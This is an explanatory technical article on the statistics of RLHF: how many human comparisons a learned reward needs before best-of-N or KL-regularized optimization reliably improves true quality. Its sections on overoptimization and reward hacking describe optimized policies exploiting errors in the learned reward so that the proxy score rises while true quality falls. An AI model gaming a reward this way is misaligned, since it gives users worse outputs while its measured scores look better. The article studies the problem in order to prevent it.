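# How many comparisons are needed before optimizing against a learned reward is safe

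## What is a learned reward, and what would make optimizing it safe?

A learned reward, also called a reward model or proxy reward, is a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number meant to track how good the output is. Developers fit it to comparisons, which are judgments, usually made by people, about which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. They then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly, or generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Training a model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces RLHF to work from 2011 on learning behaviour from preferences instead of numerical rewards.

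The true reward is the quality one wants to increase. For a task such as explaining something well, nobody can write it down as a formula, so the learned reward estimates it from n comparisons. Comparisons cost money to collect, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, estimates that getting the most out of human data takes hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. How large n must be before optimizing against the estimate reliably raises the true reward depends partly on statistics and partly on what one is willing to call safe.

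### From comparisons to a score

Developers ask labellers for comparisons because they are easier to give than written answers or individual scores. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one takes less skill than writing a good one. Scoring answers one at a time is harder than comparing them because the labeller has no fixed standard for the scores.

Take a prompt that asks why the sky is blue, and two answers to it. Answer A explains in four sentences that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Answer B contains the same explanation inside a page of history. Most readers prefer A, though some prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ties the rate of agreement to a difference in reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the true rewards of the two answers, then

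P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. At a margin of 0, A and B are equally likely to be preferred. At a margin of 1, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. It rises to 88% at a margin of 2 and 99.3% at a margin of 5.

To fit a learned reward r̂, the developer adds up a loss over all n comparisons and adjusts r̂ until the total is as small as possible. For one comparison the logistic loss is

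−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))))],

which is the same quantity as log(1 + exp(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen))). Minimizing the total amounts to choosing the scores under which the observed judgments are most probable. Suppose r̂ currently places A one unit above B. A judgment in favour of A then adds 0.31 to the loss, and a judgment in favour of B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 readers choose A, the total is smallest at a gap of log(73/27), about 0.99, close to the true margin of 1. Ten readers give a much rougher estimate: seven votes for A put the gap at 0.85, nine votes put it at 2.2, and ten out of ten put it at infinity, since the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows.

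Real datasets usually contain many pairs of answers, with only a few judgments of each. The learned reward r̂ is typically a language model with an added output that yields a single number, so it can score unseen answers correctly only by generalizing from other prompts and answers.

The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the scores of both answers changes no probability, and adding a different constant for each prompt would not affect any comparison, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton shift every learned reward so that the unoptimized model averages zero before comparing them. The chosen answer may also be a poor one, since it only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

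A numerical true reward may not exist. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if people supply only comparisons, it is unclear whether anything beyond the ordering of outputs is real, and that developers assume the Bradley-Terry model largely for convenience. Experimenters often avoid this problem by choosing a large, fixed reward model and defining its score, the gold reward, as the true reward.

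### From a score to an optimized policy

A policy is a model treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The base policy, or reference policy, is the model before optimization against the learned reward.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-N, which needs no training. It draws N outputs from the base policy, scores each with the learned reward r̂ and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the base policy produces a better answer A and a worse answer B equally often. The answer that r̂ scores lower is kept only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1 in 16 for N = 4 and 1 in 65,536 for N = 16. So if r̂ wrongly ranks B above A, the user nearly always gets B, whereas the base policy would have given B only half the time. If r̂ is learned from a single comparison and the true margin is 1, it gets the ranking wrong 27% of the time.

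The other common method is KL-regularized training. The developer trains the policy to maximize

average learned reward − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ base policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under that policy than under the base policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution to this problem, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to its base probability times exp(r̂/β). A smaller β therefore means stronger optimization. In the sky example with a learned gap of 1, the optimized policy gives answer A 73% of the time when β = 1, 88% of the time when β = 0.5, and almost always when β = 0.1.

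A KL budget is a cap K on this divergence. A policy that makes every output it produces e^K times as likely as before uses exactly K nats. A budget of 2 nats therefore corresponds to a factor of about 7, and a budget of 10 to a factor of about 22,000.

Best-of-N also increases KL divergence from the base policy, by an amount usually given as log N − (N−1)/N. If we rank all possible outputs by learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the rank u of a draw from the base policy is uniformly distributed, and the rank of the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log N + (N−1)·log u, over best-of-N draws, for which log u averages −1/N. For N = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For N = 1,000 it gives 5.9 and for N = 60,000 about 10, so each additional nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

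Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample has the same form as the sky example. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The expression is accurate when the same output is rarely drawn more than once, as with long answers that each have a tiny probability.

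The same KL budget can allow different amounts of optimization depending on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N to reach a comparable amount of optimization. They also note that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the learned reward nor the true one, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and use little KL.

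Either method raises the learned reward, more or less by construction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that best-of-N improves on the base policy, on average, in the reward used for selection. We can't conclude anything about the true reward from this without an assumption that links it to the learned reward.

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The gap between the two can also widen without overoptimization. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting outputs with a high learned reward then raises the true reward half as fast as the learned one, because the other half of the gain is noise. For the true reward to fall, there must be something more,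 such as errors that grow as the policy moves towards outputs unlike the labelled ones. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a learned reward may keep favouring length well after it stops helping. Experiments have repeatedly found that the true reward rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Whether n comparisons are enough depends on which of four conditions the developer wants to guarantee.

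**No worse than the base policy.** *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this threshold to define reward hacking, which occurs when a learned or hand-written reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The threshold is natural because a developer who ends up below it would have done better to leave the model alone. A developer can also meet it without any comparisons by not optimizing, so it constrains anything only for a given KL budget or a required improvement.

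A definition of safety must also specify how often the condition should hold. In the sky example with a margin of 1, a developer who collects one comparison and then applies best-of-N with a large N gains 0.23 units of true reward on average over the possible judgments, but in 27% of cases the resulting policy is worse than the base policy. Because a developer usually collects one dataset and gets one policy from it, a guarantee that holds with high probability is more useful than a guarantee about the average, but it requires more comparisons.

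One criterion for safety is **regret below a set tolerance**. Regret is the average true reward of a chosen comparison policy minus that of the policy obtained. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure and allows the comparison policy to be any policy with high true reward. A comparison policy is much harder to match when it favours outputs that the base policy hardly ever produces, a problem known as poor coverage.

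A regret tolerance can be stricter or looser than the base-policy condition. Suppose the margin between A and B is only 0.01, so that ranking them correctly would take a great many comparisons. A policy that always returns B is worse than the base policy, but its regret against always returning A is only 0.01, which a tolerance of 0.05 permits. If the margin is 4 and the optimized policy returns A 60% of the time, it comfortably beats the base policy, but its regret is 1.6, which exceeds the same tolerance.

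Measuring regret in these units treats the numerical values of the true reward as meaningful. Sriraman and Block doubt that we should do this, and instead measure regret by win rate, the probability that an output of the policy beats an output of the base policy, with ties counting half. Win-rate regret stays low if r̂ orders typical pairs correctly and the base policy is adequate. But ordering most pairs correctly does not bound regret in average true reward, because the outputs in the few misordered pairs may differ enormously in true reward.

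One condition for safety is that **further optimization never lowers the true reward**. In its strict form, this condition is almost impossible to meet. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never reduce the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

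A learned reward can rank every output correctly and still favor the worse of two policies. For example, three outputs might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and learned rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always returns the middle output has a learned reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1. A policy that returns the best output 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time averages 0.8 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. More comparisons would shrink the error in the middle output's learned reward, but any remaining error would still leave some pair of policies for which this happens.

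The condition becomes attainable if it only has to hold along the path that one particular method takes. In the same three-output case, best-of-N raises the true reward at every step because it depends only on how the learned reward orders the outputs, and that order is correct. Huang and colleagues prove that when the ordering has errors, plain best-of-N can degrade once N passes a threshold. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, is what they call scaling-monotonic, meaning that its performance does not degrade as N grows. It penalizes large departures from the base policy, and past a certain point extra draws stop raising even the learned reward. Sriraman and Block give a variant of best-of-N with a similar guarantee for win rate. In these methods the protection comes mostly from the algorithm, though the comparisons still determine how high the true reward is when it levels off.

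Safety can mean that the policy produces **no catastrophic output**. Low average regret doesn't guarantee this, because an output with a true reward 1,000 units below normal, returned once in a million prompts, adds only 0.001 to regret. Large regret doesn't imply harm either, since a policy may fall well short of an excellent comparison policy and still do good.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore measure from two other reference points. Baseline value is the value attained if nobody deploys the AI agent at all, which is different from the value of the base policy. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has no relation to human preferences; formally, it is independent of the true reward and follows the distribution with the shortest description. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

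V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

Their toy example places an agent on a grid where past human effort has already brought things close to a desirable spot. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance at or below 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a small fraction of the distance between the two values. The same group's earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), used an agent that optimizes an unrelated reward as its lower reference. They dropped this reference because it made the definition depend on what such an agent would achieve.

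Their definition applies to expected performance, so it does not rule out a single catastrophic output. Comparisons alone also cannot identify which outputs are catastrophic. An output is catastrophic if its true reward falls below some fixed level, but comparisons determine only differences in reward. A learned reward may therefore rank two catastrophic outputs correctly without showing that both are catastrophic. Locating the level requires an anchor, such as a plain refusal known to be acceptable, among the outputs that labellers compare.

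## How many comparisons does it take to rank a fixed set of items?

The statistical theory of paired comparisons is most complete for a fixed list of d items, each with an unknown score, where the experimenter may compare any two. The items can be photographs, chess players or language models. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses as its motivating example Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

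With two items, only the number of votes matters. Suppose each voter picks the better item with probability 1/2 + Δ. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. It follows that the majority is right with probability at least 1 − δ once

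n ≥ log(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

At a margin of 1, Δ is 0.23, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 29 votes for 95% confidence. At a margin of 0.1, Δ is 0.025, and the number rises to about 2,400. These figures are conservative, and an exact calculation reduces the 29 to 11, but halving a small Δ still roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The same inverse-square dependence on Δ holds for longer lists.

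### Estimating the scores

With more than two items, it also matters which pairs people compare. Draw a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone compares, and give each line a weight equal to the share of the n comparisons spent on that pair. This drawing is the comparison graph. Its Laplacian L is a d × d matrix that turns a list v of score errors into a single number:

vᵀLv = sum over compared pairs (j, k) of weight(j, k) × (v_j − v_k)².

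This number is the average squared error in the estimated margin, taken over the comparisons in the dataset.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove bounds on the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the least favourable scores. For Bradley-Terry and similar models, the average squared margin error is of order d/n, where d is the number of items and n the number of comparisons. This rate holds for any connected comparison graph once n is large enough. Maximum likelihood, which for Bradley-Terry means minimizing the logistic loss, achieves it. To show that no method does better, they construct many lists of scores that differ substantially but would produce almost the same votes, so no method can reliably identify the true list from n comparisons. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor, which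 depends on how widely the scores may range.

The ordinary squared error is the sum of the squared errors of the d scores, after shifting the scores so that they sum to zero. It depends heavily on the graph, because some patterns of error barely change the margins between compared pairs. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, λ₂, is the smallest value of vᵀLv over all error patterns v whose entries sum to zero and whose squared entries sum to 1. (The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, since adding a constant to every score changes no margin.) If the graph falls into two unconnected parts, raising every score in one part by a constant and lowering every score in the other by a constant changes no compared margin, so λ₂ is 0 and the two parts cannot be placed relative to each other from the data.

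Dividing the margin error by λ₂ gives Shah and colleagues' upper bound on the squared error, which is of order d/(λ₂n). Their lower bound is of order d²/n for any graph. The two bounds are often of the same order. Each comparison adds 2 to the trace of the unscaled matrix, so the eigenvalues of L sum to 2. The smallest is 0, so the other d − 1 average 2/(d − 1), and λ₂ cannot exceed that average. When λ₂ is within a constant factor of 2/(d − 1), the upper bound is also of order d²/n. This happens when people compare every pair equally often, and also in an expander, a sparse graph in which no large group of items is poorly linked to the rest. An expander is better when comparisons are limited, because covering every pair even once takes d(d − 1)/2 of them.

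In a chain, where people compare each item only with its neighbours, λ₂ falls as 1/d³. The upper bound is then of order d⁴/n and the lower bound of order d³/n, so they differ by a factor of d. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the true error is proportional to tr(L†)/n. Here tr(L†) is the trace of the Laplacian's pseudo-inverse, which equals the sum of the reciprocals of the Laplacian's nonzero eigenvalues. They prove this conjecture for a related model in which each comparison returns a numerical difference with Gaussian noise.

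For nearly equal items under the Bradley-Terry model, standard large-sample theory gives the total variance as 4 × tr(L†)/n. With 100 such items, a typical error of 0.1 per score means the squared errors add up to 1. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to reach that error for four designs, each spreading its comparisons evenly over the pairs it uses.

| Design | tr(L†) | Comparisons |
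|---|---|---|
| All against all | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| One hub item against each of the others | 9,700 | 38,800 |
| Two groups of 50, all against all within each, one pair joining them | 68,500 | 274,000 |
| Chain of neighbours | 165,000 | 660,000 |

The chain needs about 34 times as many comparisons as all-against-all. With 19,600 comparisons, both designs estimate the margin between two neighbours in the chain with a standard error of about 0.14. But the chain estimates the margin between the first and last items by adding 99 estimated steps, which raises the standard error to 1.4, while all-against-all keeps it at about 0.14. A developer who tested the chain's scores on fresh comparisons between neighbours would not detect this larger error.

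*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) describes the same effect in electrical terms. If each compared pair is a resistor, resistances add up along a chain and fall where many routes run in parallel. When people compare each linked pair many times, the relative error in the items' estimated qualities scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, and no method can beat this by more than logarithmic factors. Shah and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in human judgments. They recruited 140 crowd workers for each of three tasks (judging the areas of circles, people's ages in photographs and distances between cities) and assigned each worker to one of five comparison graphs. Comparing every pair generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest.

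### Recovering an order

The number of comparisons needed depends on how the optimizer uses the scores. Best-of-N needs only the top item among its N draws, while KL-regularized training also uses the sizes of the score differences.

Define an item's win rate as the chance that it beats another item drawn at random from the list. Write Δ_k for the gap in win rate between the items in places k and k + 1. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, consider pairs that the experimenter fixes in advance by random choice, and rank the items simply by how many comparisons they win. To find the exact top k, this method takes a number of comparisons of order

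d log d / Δ_k².

They also prove that no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor, even if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. That factor can be large, though. The gap at which they guarantee success is 56 times the gap at which they prove failure, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,100 in the number of comparisons. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) determines the best possible constant for the Bradley-Terry model and shows that maximum likelihood achieves it, while the spectral method, a popular alternative based on the eigenvector of a matrix of wins, does not.

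Recovering the full order requires every gap between adjacent items' win rates to be large enough, so the smallest gap replaces Δ_k. The d win rates all lie between 0 and 1, so the smallest gap is at most 1/(d − 1), and the number of comparisons is at least of order d³ log d. For 100 items, that is about 4.5 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. By the same calculation, finding only the best item takes about 46,000 if its win rate is 0.1 above the runner-up's.

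A developer may not need every position to be correct. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) shows that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the lowest achievable ranking error falls exponentially with the amount of data when the gaps between scores are large relative to the noise, but only polynomially when they are small. Estimating the scores themselves with a typical error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons on a good graph, regardless of the gaps. This holds even when items are exactly tied, which makes the true order impossible to recover.

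### Choosing pairs as the votes come in

An experimenter who can see the votes so far can stop comparing items whose position is already clear. The algorithm of Heckel and colleagues compares each remaining item with random opponents and keeps a confidence interval around its win rate. Once the interval lies clearly on one side of the boundary between places k and k + 1, the algorithm retires the item. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is

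sum over items i of 1 / (gap of item i)²,

where the gap of an item is the distance from its win rate to the nearest win rate on the other side of the boundary. No method that must work for all sets of win probabilities does much better.

The saving from adaptive choice depends on how the win rates are spread. Suppose 100 items have win rates spaced 0.005 apart, and the aim is to find the best one. The sum is about 105,000, compared with 18 million for pairs fixed in advance, although additional logarithmic factors reduce the difference. Adaptive choice can save up to a factor of about d. It saves nothing if the top k items all have the same win rate and the remaining items all share a lower one, because every item is then equally hard to place.

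Heckel and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry assumption reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor when no win probability is close to 0 or 1. The saving is larger if the better item nearly always wins, because the task becomes ordinary sorting. Relying on the assumption is also risky. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the Bradley-Terry win probabilities with random numbers in simulations with ten items, two algorithms built for more structured preferences often returned the wrong item, while their own algorithm kept its accuracy.

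For the full order with adaptive pairs, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, give upper and lower bounds that match under mild conditions. Write Δ_i for the distance from 1/2 of the win probability in item i's closest contest. The count is then of order

sum over items i of (1/Δ_i²) × (log(d/δ) + log log(1/Δ_i)).

A few close contests therefore use up many comparisons, but they no longer raise the cost of placing all the other items.

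Near-ties do not matter at all if any nearly best item will do. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, look for an item that the best one beats with probability at most 1/2 + ε. They run a knockout tournament in which each match consists of repeated comparisons. Later rounds have fewer matches, so the algorithm can afford more repetitions in each. The number of matches halves from round to round while the repetitions per match grow by a factor of about 1.6, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, so the first few rounds dominate the cost. The total is of order

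(d/ε²) × log(1/δ),

which is optimal up to a constant. For a nearly correct top k, *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) replaces log(1/δ) with log(k/δ), again with a matching lower bound. Falahatgar and colleagues also show that a nearly correct full order takes at least of order d log d/ε², and they come close to that figure.

Goldberger and Rudi determine the exact constant in the number of comparisons needed to find the top k adaptively as δ approaches zero. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the pair of items, one inside the estimated top k and one outside, whose estimated order has the least support in the data, then chooses the comparisons that best resolve that order. In simulations with up to 100 items and δ = 0.01, it needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods when scores were drawn at random from a fixed range. When scores were evenly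 spaced, the number of comparisons it needed grew with the length of the list, whereas an older method's did not, because the new stopping rule is too conservative at moderate δ.

### The price of random label errors

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for honest disagreement. Labellers also misread answers and click the wrong button. Suppose such slips reverse a share η of the labels at random. If item A would have won with probability p, its recorded win probability is (1 − η)p + η(1 − p). *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with noisy preferences, uses this relation, which rearranges to

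recorded probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2η) × (p − 1/2).

If each label is flipped at random with probability η, every gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same multiplier for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). Since the bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, restoring the original bound takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons.

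Collecting several labels for each example does not remove this factor. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) calculates how many labels are needed to learn a yes-or-no rule when noisy labels are first cleaned by majority vote. The total contains the same factor and has slightly worse logarithmic terms. A lower bound in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains the factor even for a learner with access to quantum superpositions of the examples.

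Random label flips leave the order of the candidates intact. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) explains that a rule with fewer errors on clean labels also disagrees less, on average, with randomly flipped ones, so enough data still leads to the right rule. A bias that labellers share, such as a preference for longer answers, can change the order, and more of the same labels will not correct it.

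Flipped labels distort the sizes of the scores more than their order. If 25% of labels are flipped and the developer fits the ordinary logistic loss, a true margin of 1 comes out as 0.47 and a margin of 5 as 1.08, however large n is. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this by subtracting, for each comparison, a suitable fraction of the loss that the opposite label would have produced, and then rescaling. On average this recovers the loss on clean labels. The correction requires the flip rate, which they assume is known in their theory and tune by cross-validation in practice.

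The flip rate η is hard to predict. Shah and colleagues tested crowd workers on five comparison tasks with known answers and found error rates from 6%, when workers compared the areas of circles, to 40%, when they compared numbers of spelling mistakes. These rates include both careless slips and mistakes on close calls, so they cannot be used directly as η.

### Why the counts do not carry over to language model outputs

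All of these counts grow at least in proportion to d. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units in which language models write), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Most are gibberish, but the sensible answers to an open question still far outnumber the comparisons anyone could collect.

Shah and Wainwright point out that if an experimenter compares randomly chosen pairs from d items and makes fewer than about (d log d)/4 comparisons, at least √d items on average never appear in any comparison, so nobody can rank them. For 100 items, 115 comparisons leave about ten out of every comparison. Nearly all of a language model's possible outputs are never compared.

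The comparison graph of a preference dataset is also disconnected. It has no lines between prompts, which is harmless in itself because a policy never has to choose between answers to different prompts. But a dataset with one pair per prompt links only two of each prompt's many possible answers, so λ₂ is 0 for every prompt's full set of answers. Goldberger and Rudi note that if the scores can take any value, a disconnected design gives no information about the relative order of items in different parts.

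A learned reward generalizes from the labelled answers to the rest, so the number of comparisons needed depends on some measure of the fitted function's flexibility instead of the number of items. The bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, uses the number of policy parameters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that margins and links between outputs still matter for general reward functions. The source of the labelled pairs also becomes important. Chowdhury and colleagues draw them from the base policy, and their guarantee on the final reward requires the features that the reward depends on to be well represented in those outputs.

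## How many are needed to score outputs that were never compared?

A learned reward can score an output that nobody has compared because it works from features of the output. A feature map φ turns a prompt x and an output y into a list of d numbers, and a linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y).

The comparisons then only have to determine the d weights, no matter how many outputs exist. From here on, d is the number of features instead of the number of items.

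Suppose answers to the sky question have two features, accuracy from 0 to 1 and length in hundreds of words. Answers A and B both have accuracy 1, but A has length 1 and B has length 5. If the weight on length is −0.25, A leads B by a margin of 1. A developer who estimates this weight from votes on A and B can apply it to any two answers to any prompt. The developer can't estimate the weight on accuracy from the same votes, because A and B are equally accurate.

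*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that returns the score. The features are then whatever the model computes just before that layer, rather than chosen by hand. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 of them. Developers then usually train the whole network, which changes the features, whereas the linear theory assumes they are fixed.

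Features also limit what the reward can express, because two outputs that φ maps to the same point must receive the same reward, however many labellers prefer one of them (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, 2026).

### The bound for linear rewards

The standard result is Lemma 3.1 of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. It assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with a linear true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ then satisfy

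‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here θ* is the vector of true weights, n is the number of comparisons and C is a fixed constant. B is the maximum length allowed for the weight vector, and L is the largest length of any output's feature vector. The number γ depends on L, lies between 0 and 1/4, and shrinks as the range of possible rewards widens. The analyst chooses λ, a small positive number that keeps the formula usable when the comparisons give no information about some combination of features. If they give information about every combination, λ can be 0, and the error is of order √(d/(γ²n)).

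The norm on the left depends on the data. For each comparison, let z be the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over all n comparisons. For an error v in the weights, the squared norm is

vᵀ(Σ + λI)v = average of (v·z)² + λ × (squared length of v).

When λ = 0, this is the average squared error in the estimated margins of the compared pairs, the same quantity that the Laplacian gave for a list of items. Ranking items is the special case where each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Σ is then the Laplacian, and the bound has the d/n rate that Shah and colleagues proved.

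Because votes are random, the average logistic loss has a nonzero slope at the true weights θ*, but its size is only of order √(d/n). The loss also curves upwards by at least γ in every direction that the norm measures, so its minimum cannot lie much further from θ* than the slope divided by γ.

Standard large-sample theory gives a rough count without the unknown constant. With d features and n comparisons, the average squared margin error is about 4d/n when the compared outputs are nearly equal in reward. A typical error of 0.1 therefore requires 400 comparisons per feature. For 4,096 features, that is 1.6 million comparisons, while a typical error of 0.5 requires about 65,000. The requirement may be lower, since Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If the features varied in only 200 directions, 80,000 comparisons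 would give a typical error of 0.1.

These figures describe pairs that resemble the labelled ones. For a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the margin is at most

√(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z) × ‖θ̂ − θ*‖.

The first factor is large when few of the labelled pairs differ in the direction of z. Suppose the compared answers typically differ by 1 unit in length but by only 0.1 in accuracy, and the two differences are uncorrelated. Estimating the weight on length with a standard error of 0.1 then takes 400 comparisons, and estimating the weight on accuracy as precisely takes 40,000. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing next the pair for which this factor is largest. They also construct a case in which the policy that always picks the highest-scoring output stays poor at every n, because the optimizer selects outputs that the data cover badly.

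### The cost of a wide reward range

The formula for γ is

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)),

which is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a margin of LB. The curve flattens as margins grow, so a large error in the margin barely changes the predicted votes. The table gives the factor 1/γ² by which the bound multiplies the number of comparisons, along with 1/γ.

| LB | Win probability at that margin | 1/γ² | 1/γ |
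|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 26 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 490 | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,600 | 150 |

The figures could be far higher. Rewards in this setting range from −LB to LB, so two outputs can differ by as much as 2LB, and the paper's theorem for rankings uses 2LB in the formula. At LB = 5, that raises 1/γ² to nearly 500 million.

Part of the 1/γ² factor comes from the proof. Large-sample theory gives a factor of at most 1/γ, and it reaches 1/γ only if every comparison is as lopsided as the range allows. The factor is near 4 for a dataset made up mostly of close pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting policy's regret that does not contain γ.

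The rest of the exponential increase in comparisons is real for lopsided pairs. Suppose two good answers have rewards 5 and 6 units above that of a bad one, and labellers only compare them with the bad one. The good answers win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling which is better with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,400 comparisons for each, but only 11 in total if labellers compare the two directly. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that the exponential increase is a weakness of earlier algorithms and not just of their analysis. Those algorithms collect new comparisons during training, and some of them keep drawing one of the two outputs from the base policy, which the improving policy soon beats almost every time.

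Their remedy is to replace the opponent at intervals with the best policy found so far, so that contests stay close. The number of comparisons then grows as the seventh power of the reward range R instead of exponentially. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is still larger than e^R for every range from 2 to 21, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Chen and colleagues tested two ways of forming pairs. One drew both outputs from the latest policy, and the other drew one of the two from the initial model. After three rounds, the resulting policies beat the initial model 91.2% and 89.4% of the time, respectively, so by that measure using the initial model's outputs made the result only modestly worse.

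### Margin and connectivity

Close pairs help estimate the size of a margin, but pairs with wide margins are easier to order correctly. Pukdee and colleagues separate these effects in a bound that also covers nonlinear rewards. They measure accuracy as the share of random test pairs that the learned reward orders the same way as the true reward. The learned reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the true margin.

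The error depends on connectivity. Take any two reward functions f and g that the developer might fit. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average squared difference between their margins on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test outputs).

If connectivity is close to 0, there are two functions that nearly agree on all the labelled pairs but score the test outputs very differently, so the comparisons provide hardly any evidence for choosing between them. For a list of items, connectivity is equivalent to the Laplacian's λ₂. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features.

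The accuracy is then at least

(share of test pairs with true margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for whichever k makes this largest, where D is a constant. For example, if the average squared margin error is 0.04, at most 4% of pairs can have an error of 1 or more. If 90% of the test pairs have a margin of at least 1, the accuracy is at least 86%. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the fitted functions and typically falls as 1/√n, so halving the second part of the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

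Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural network. Spacing the true scores evenly, which widens the narrowest margins without changing the order, raised accuracy substantially when n was small and less as n grew. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and could still be poor when it was high. Choosing the rejected outputs to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already wide.

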